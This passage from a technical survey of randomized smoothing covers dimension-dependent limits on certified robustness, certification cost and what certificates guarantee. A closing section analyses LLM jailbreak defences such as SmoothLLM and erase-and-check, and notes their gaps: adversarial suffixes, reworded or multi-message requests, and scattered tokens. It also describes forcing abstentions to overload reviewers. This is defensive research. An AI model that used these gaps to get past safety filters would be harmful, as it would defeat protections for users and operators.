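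This forces the noise to spread out. For a shift of length L, no interval of length L along the direction of the shift can contain more than a share Δ of the noise, so the noise must occupy at least 1/Δ such intervals. Under an ℓ∞ limit of r, the attacker can move each of the d values up or down by r, and every such shift has length r√d. At least d/2 of these shifts are perpendicular to each other. With four values, for example, the patterns (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, −, +) are all perpendicular.

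By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared noise along perpendicular directions adds up. Each direction needs an amount proportional to (r√d)², or r²d, and the number of directions is itself proportional to d. The total squared noise must therefore grow as r²d², or r²d for each pixel value. Under an ℓ2 limit the perpendicular shifts have length r, not r√d, and the noise per value need not grow at all. For ℓ∞, the exact statement is

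average squared noise per value ≥ (r²d / 800) × (1 − Δ)/Δ².

Blum and colleagues also showed that the noise cannot be concentrated in a few pixels. They removed the noisiest value, applied the theorem to the rest and repeated this, finding that the same growth holds for at least 99% of the values.

For r = 8/255, d = 150,528 and a score gap of 0.5, the formula gives an average squared noise of 0.37, or a root-mean-square of about 0.6 per value. The table compares this with the bound for independent noise and with the σ at which Gaussian noise certifies 8/255, assuming two classes and exact knowledge of p_A.

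| Score gap | p_A | Any noise must exceed (Blum and colleagues) | Independent noise must exceed (Kumar and colleagues) | Gaussian noise needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 8.6 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The general theorem is much stronger on how the required noise grows with dimension than on how much noise any particular image size requires. A classifier can still be useful with noise of 0.6, since Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were right on about half of ImageNet images at similar levels. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and the bound vanishes as the score gap approaches 1. No distribution can avoid the factor of √d, and Gaussian noise matches that growth rate. But at 224 by 224, the theorem does not rule out a distribution that does much better than Gaussian noise, provided its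 values are not independent across pixels.

Blum and colleagues tested ordinary Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255. They trained the base classifier f with TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalises the network when its output changes under attack. The smoothed classifier reached a certified accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 60.8% for SmoothAdv without extra data and at most 54.0% for methods that don't use smoothing. Blum and colleagues regard anything below 70% as too low for security-critical tasks.

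### Noise that varies with the image

Yang and colleagues derived the same rate with a different proof, which also covers noise whose distribution changes from image to image. They treat smoothing as a map from each image to the distribution of its noisy copies. For robustness, the distributions for nearby images must overlap heavily. For smoothing to be useful, some f must also be able to tell apart the distributions for distant images. A map that meets both requirements roughly preserves distances, and a classical result in geometry limits how well any map of this kind can preserve ℓ∞ distances, so the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The constants in the theorem are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate a limit for a particular image size.

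Yang and colleagues call their condition for usefulness very mild, but for ℓ∞ it is stricter than that suggests. For any two images at distance 1 or more, some f must distinguish their clouds. Two photographs that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1, but a classifier of everyday objects does not need to tell them apart.

### Whether the noise destroys the image

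Blum and colleagues conclude that in large enough images the required noise will "dominate the useful information" and leave a trivial classifier. However, their theorem bounds only the noise, not the accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels share much of their information. Averaging every 2 by 2 block halves the standard deviation of the noise and halves the image's width and height. If f can classify the small image at noise level σ, it can classify the large one at 2σ by averaging first. Doubling the resolution doubles √d, but doubling σ also doubles R, so R/√d stays the same.

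For a fixed task, the noise can grow as the theorems require without lowering certified accuracy. The SmoothAdv classifier certifies 24% of CIFAR-10 images at about 8/255. If the same pictures were available at 224 by 224, one could average every 7 by 7 block and pass the 32 by 32 result to the same network. With σ seven times larger, the votes would be unchanged and R would also be seven times larger. Certified accuracy at 8/255 would still be 24%, even with 49 times as many values per image.

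Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to 48 and 64, raised σ in proportion from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and obtained similar curves of certified accuracy. They present this as evidence that the ℓ∞ radius is proportional to σ/√d. The experiment also shows that a classifier can tolerate twice the noise when the image has four times as many values.

Kumar and colleagues tested the resolution argument on CIFAR-10 images 8, 16 and 32 pixels across, with σ fixed at 0.12. As resolution increased, p_A rose enough to outweigh the shrinkage, even for ℓp norms with p above 2. The effect did not carry over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, where the ℓ2 radii at σ = 0.25 were not much larger, so the ℓ∞ radii fell almost as fast as 1/√d. They explain that people use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail.

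That is probably right, but the comparison is not a clean test, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. The argument also depends on raising σ along with the resolution, and at σ = 0.25 the ceiling on the radius left little room for a sevenfold increase.

Averaging a 224 by 224 ImageNet image down to 32 by 32 reduces noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 to about 0.46. Some of the picture survives, but to certify changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, f would have to sort such thumbnails into 1,000 classes with almost no errors across the noisy copies.

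### Using more information about the classifier

The theorems apply to certificates that hold for every f with the measured class probabilities. A real network is one particular f, and further measurements can rule out the worst cases. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* takes these measurements with a second noise distribution. In the ImageNet version, this distribution produces only noise vectors below a certain length. If f classifies the input correctly under all of them, it cannot be the worst-case half-space, which would misclassify some.

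If f makes no errors on these shorter vectors, and the smoothing noise puts more weight near the centre than a Gaussian does, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ at any resolution, or about 2.5/255 at σ = 0.5. But no finite number of samples can confirm that f makes no errors, and allowing for sampling error quickly suppresses the ℓ2 radius's growth with d.

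The measured gains are modest. With plain noise training, certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 2.0 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, that radius corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.3/255. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods still did as well or slightly better.

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) also attribute the limits to certificates using information about f from only one noise distribution. They examined noise spread uniformly within a ball. Wherever the usual certificate is tight, the vote for the top class must fall as the ball widens. On CIFAR-10, the vote rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a better certificate must exist for those images. They proved that using enough noise distributions would bring the certificate arbitrarily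 close to the true robustness of g, but the number their proof requires grows exponentially with d. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method by Dvijotham and colleagues that collects many more statistics about f but is about 100 times slower than methods that use only p_A.

### Smoothing fewer dimensions

The theorems also assume that the noise covers every dimension of the input. Blum and colleagues suggested compressing the image before smoothing it, and Pfrommer and colleagues (2023) later developed a version of this idea that projects the input into fewer dimensions. Their method increases the guaranteed volume of the certified region, which is a different measure from its radius.

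Another way to restrict the noise is to discard some of the noisy copies, such as those on which f has low confidence, and count votes among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, showed that this can invalidate the ℓ2 certificate. If a filter discards 90% of the copies and f labels 90% of the rest as class A, A's vote is 0.9, but the smoothing theorem applies to the share of all copies that were both kept and labelled A, which is only 9%. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, putting the filtered vote into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19 at a point only 0.10 from where the answer changes.

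The usual formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For other filters, computing each class's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones, always gives a valid radius. In the example, this radius is exactly 0.10. Neither approach removes the ℓ∞ limit.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split the image instead. (Their method shares its name with Sun, Mao and Vechev's method for choosing σ, but the two are unrelated.) They divide the pixels of every 2 by 2 block between two smaller images, smooth each with its own classifier and add the resulting class probabilities. If p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities for the winning class, the certified ℓ2 radius is

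R = (σ/√2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both classifiers have the same p_A as a classifier that sees the whole image, R is √2 times the usual radius. But each classifier sees only part of the image, which may lower its accuracy. Xia and colleagues report better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the gain in radius is a constant factor, so it doesn't change the growth with d.

They motivate the split by claiming that even the ℓ2 radius shrinks as 1/√d, based on a bound they quote from Wu and colleagues (2021). Apart from a tiny correction for sampling, the bound is 5/√d times the radius of the ball that contains a share p_A of the noise. The first factor falls with d, but for Gaussian noise at fixed σ the ball grows, because almost all the noise vectors have a length close to σ√d. The product therefore stays near 5σ in any dimension, which is above the largest radius CERTIFY can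 return.

Xia and colleagues illustrate the decline with a plot that sets σ to 1/√d, so the decline follows from that choice. The measured ℓ2 results show no such trend. At radius 2.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet images and 7% of CIFAR-10 images, although the ImageNet images have 49 times as many values.

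## The cost of certification and what it guarantees in deployed systems

There are two ways to run a smoothed classifier. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, and needs around 100,000 noisy copies of the input. PREDICT returns only a class and can work with 100 copies. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet experiments, certifying one image took 110 seconds, while predicting its class from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

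PREDICT counts the votes for the two leading classes and returns the winner if its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g's is at most the chosen error rate. At a rate of 0.001, if only two classes get votes, the winner needs 67 votes out of 100, about 55% of 1,000 or about 52% of 10,000, so smaller samples lead to more abstentions. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 samples, it classified 65% of images correctly.

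### Forced abstention

Those abstention rates are for ordinary images, and an attacker can raise them. The certificate guarantees that g's answer stays the same within the radius R, but near the edge the vote for that answer may fall to just over one half. A system that estimates the vote from samples can't distinguish this from a tie, so it abstains.

In the earlier two-class example with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.64, a perturbation of length 0.5 could lower the top class's share of the vote from 90% to 61%. With 100 samples, PREDICT would then abstain nearly nine times in ten.

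Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead. With two classes, the winner's vote stays above a chosen level q for perturbations shorter than

σ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With 100 samples, PREDICT almost always answers if the true vote is at least 80%. With 10,000, the vote only needs to be at least 53.5%. In the example, the system therefore reliably gives its answer within a radius of about 0.22 with 100 samples and 0.60 with 10,000. Beyond that radius but still inside R, an attacker can stop the system from answering, even if they can't make it answer wrongly. If abstentions go to human reviewers, the attacker can also overload the reviewers.

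### The cost with a diffusion denoiser

The diffusion denoisers that raised certified accuracy also require more computation per sample. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images a second. At 100,000 samples per certificate, certifying one image takes about two minutes, compared with 15 seconds in 2019 for a smaller network on a consumer graphics card. Certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level takes two weeks on one A100.

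Carlini and colleagues give an ImageNet latency of "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32, which is ambiguous. If each image takes 1.5 seconds, a certificate from 10,000 samples takes 4.2 hours. If a batch of 32 takes 1.5 seconds, the certificate takes about 8 minutes. The second reading is more plausible because they certified 1,000 images at each of three noise levels, which would take one processor about 16 days on the second reading and about 520 days on the first. Even on the second reading, an answer from 100 samples would take about five seconds, some 30 times as long as in 2019.

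*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that the samples are independent, so any number of processors can share them. Adding processors shortens certification time but doesn't change the total amount of computation.

### Cheaper certificates

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing estimates p_A from a linear approximation of the network and runs the network only once, on the clean image. It then draws up to 100,000 samples from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Drawing these samples takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network.

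Certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. The gain was largest on small devices, which can't process many noisy copies in parallel. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, the time for one small network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speed-up.

The method returns a radius for each input, but its confidence bound leaves out the approximation error. Lin and colleagues bound only the part of that error that comes from replacing a Gaussian distribution of class scores with a Dirichlet distribution. Their bound requires the class scores to vary little under noise and contains an unspecified constant. The guarantee therefore holds neither for each input nor on average.

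Their comparison also includes a safer shortcut that Voracek published in 2024. It samples the real network but uses confidence bounds that remain valid whenever sampling stops, so it can stop as soon as the votes are decisive. It took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, and its certified accuracy was within one percentage point of the standard method's.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a threshold on the network's confidence. Before deployment, they collect a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive and run the full certificate on each. They then find the lowest threshold that images failing the certificate would rarely pass on a single noisy copy. In use, the system approves an image if one noisy copy passes the threshold. It still chooses the label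 by a vote over 50 copies, so each image needs 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000, or 39 times fewer. The certification step alone needs 1,950 times fewer runs.

This guarantee holds only on average. With a tolerance of 5%, at most 5% of future inputs should pass the check after an attacker has changed their label. The attacker can also influence the check, so Zargarbashi and colleagues use the smoothing theorem to set a stricter target during calibration. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%. At radius 0.75, it is 0.08%. A few hundred images are not enough to establish a rate that low, and the basic method certifies nothing at that radius.

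On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, certified accuracy at radius 0.14 fell from 56.1% under full smoothing to 48.5%, and at radius 0.5 it fell from 47.6% to 28.0%. Running the full certificate on every image that fails the check recovers the lost coverage at radius 0.14, but reduces the saving to a factor of 2.4.

The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of the approved ones. At radius 0.5 the check approved 29% of images, so the bound would allow about one approval in six to be false. In the measurements, false approvals made up only 0.26% of all images. The bound may fail for a particular class of image, or if an attacker can choose which images arrive. The bound seems better suited to monitoring or first-line screening than to decisions where a single false approval does serious harm.

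### What a certificate guarantees

CERTIFY guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, if it returns a class and a radius R for an input x, then g returns that class at every point closer to x than R.

At α = 0.001, a service that certifies a million images a day could issue up to about 1,000 false certificates a day. With 100,000 samples, however, lowering α to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

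The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still be fragile, so a company that certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee. The certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the ℓ2 ball, even ones people would hardly notice. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can move it far outside a ball of radius 0.5.

A certified answer can also be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. At σ = 0.5, CERTIFY would give every image a radius of about 0.34. Similarly, if an attacker has pushed a photograph far enough into the region of a wrong class, CERTIFY returns that class with a radius around the altered photograph.

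A certificate is more informative when the attacker's changes are limited. Suppose nobody can change an image by more than r, and CERTIFY returns a radius larger than r for the image that arrives. The original must lie inside the certified ball, so the attack has not changed g's answer, though that answer may have been wrong from the start. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove this for certificates in general in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*

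Certification before deployment also provides a proven guarantee. If no change of size up to r alters an image's true label, then certified accuracy at radius r on the test set is, up to sampling error, a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size for images from the same distribution. The developer certifies once, on the test set, and can then answer queries with little computation. But with randomized smoothing, the bound applies to the smoothed classifier g. A deployed system that estimates g's output by running PREDICT with few samples can have accuracy below the bound, because an attacker can force it to abstain.

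### Whether such certificates are worth having

By 2023 researchers had written thousands of papers on adversarial robustness, but companies still deployed vulnerable models and few used certified defences. Mangal and colleagues take this as a reason to reconsider the case for certification. They discuss the objection that real attackers needn't stay inside the norm ball, and that many don't control every pixel, although the ball assumes they do. Others hope that larger models and more data will remove the problem.

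Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is a minimum requirement for a model in security-critical use. Some other changes can be handled in a similar way, for example by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the change in pixels. Ideally a certificate would cover every image that looks the same to a person, but nobody can define that set formally. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. They also point out that even the largest models of the time had adversarial examples.

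They also argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy, contrary to the common view. If images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, as seems to be true of standard datasets, then there exists a classifier that is perfectly accurate, robust at radius r, and easy to certify. However, training may not find it.

They defend certification but think smoothing takes too much computation for deployed systems. They prefer networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The developer calculates this limit in advance, so each certificate takes a single run of the network. These networks have since improved. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison, their best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14 rose from 35.0% for a 2023 network to 41.2% for a 2026 one. Smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 with 2,000 samples still certified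 more images, at 56.1%, but took much more computation.

Cullen and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that certificates may make systems less secure. People who hear that a model has "guaranteed" robustness may drop their other protections, which would make certification "security theater". Attacked images can also have certificates, so they argue that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, and would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think the harm from complacency would outweigh the benefit.

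The two papers agree on the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate rules out a successful attack if the attacker can't exceed the certified distance, so their claim about the absence of a certificate is too strong wherever such a limit exists. The papers disagree more about how often anyone can know that limit. A service that accepts images from strangers has no obvious reason to assume that attackers will stay within an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. The prediction that users will be misled is plausible, but it is based largely on an analogy with differential privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising.

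### Smoothing for language models

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, which consists of discrete symbols. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adds that some of a language model's input, such as the chat template that marks where each message begins, has to stay fixed. It proposes removing random parts of the text instead of adding noise.

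For simple classification, a limit on the number of edits can replace the norm ball. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The full smoothing certificate covered 89% of articles against the insertion of one token (a word or part of a word), but only 15% against five insertions.

Most of the work on chatbots concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A separate test decides whether each reply is a successful jailbreak, and the system returns one of the replies whose result matches the majority. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), reports that one extra query improved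 robustness by up to 20 times, with a modest loss of ordinary performance.

The SmoothLLM certificate covers prompts made of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix. It assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no such assumption, because CERTIFY obtains everything the theorem requires by measuring the model itself.

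Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that a jailbreak always fails after k character changes on two small models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell steadily as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero. For Llama 2, the fitted curves level off at about 1% or 4%, depending on how the characters were altered. They therefore make a weaker assumption, that the jailbreak fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. In their example, ε is 0.05, k is 6, and a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of the prompt, about ten of them in the suffix. The attack then fails on each copy with probability at least about 0.93, so a vote over ten copies should almost never fail.

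But this calculation needs an ε that holds for the particular suffix, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from the average over many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that 5% of suffixes survive every alteration and the rest survive none, in which case voting would stop only 95% of the attacks. The estimate must also be repeated for each model and type of attack, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. The certificate is therefore weak against new attacks, which certified defences were meant to withstand. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general theoretically, and reports that its method also works against adaptive attacks.

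*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which gives a firmer guarantee by a simpler argument. It replaces the norm ball with the set of prompts an attacker can make by adding up to d tokens to a harmful request. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the system erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, no suffix of up to d tokens can get it through.

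The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore the filter's accuracy on those prompts without an attack. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier fine-tuned for the task. Both figures come from tests on AdvBench. DistilBERT's harmful training examples also came from AdvBench, so it may score lower on other kinds of request. With d = 20, the system let through 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

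Certifying against suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes only 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, the number rises to about 2,000. If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, it exceeds 10²⁰. Kumar and colleagues also propose faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these have no guarantee.

Certifying "robust behaviour" in a general AI system would require a similar definition of which inputs count as variations of the same situation. Erase-and-check covers added tokens, but not a harmful request that someone has reworded or spread over several messages. The developer would also need a test of whether the behaviour had stayed the same. Comparing two classes is enough for an image classifier, but two chatbot replies can differ in every word and be equally safe. Both defences therefore use an automatic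 judge that decides only whether text is harmful. The judge's mistakes carry over into the certificate. The Llama 2 filter, for example, missed 8% of harmful prompts even without an attack. If the system acts over many steps, its earlier actions also affect its later inputs, so the definition would have to cover whole sequences of inputs and actions.
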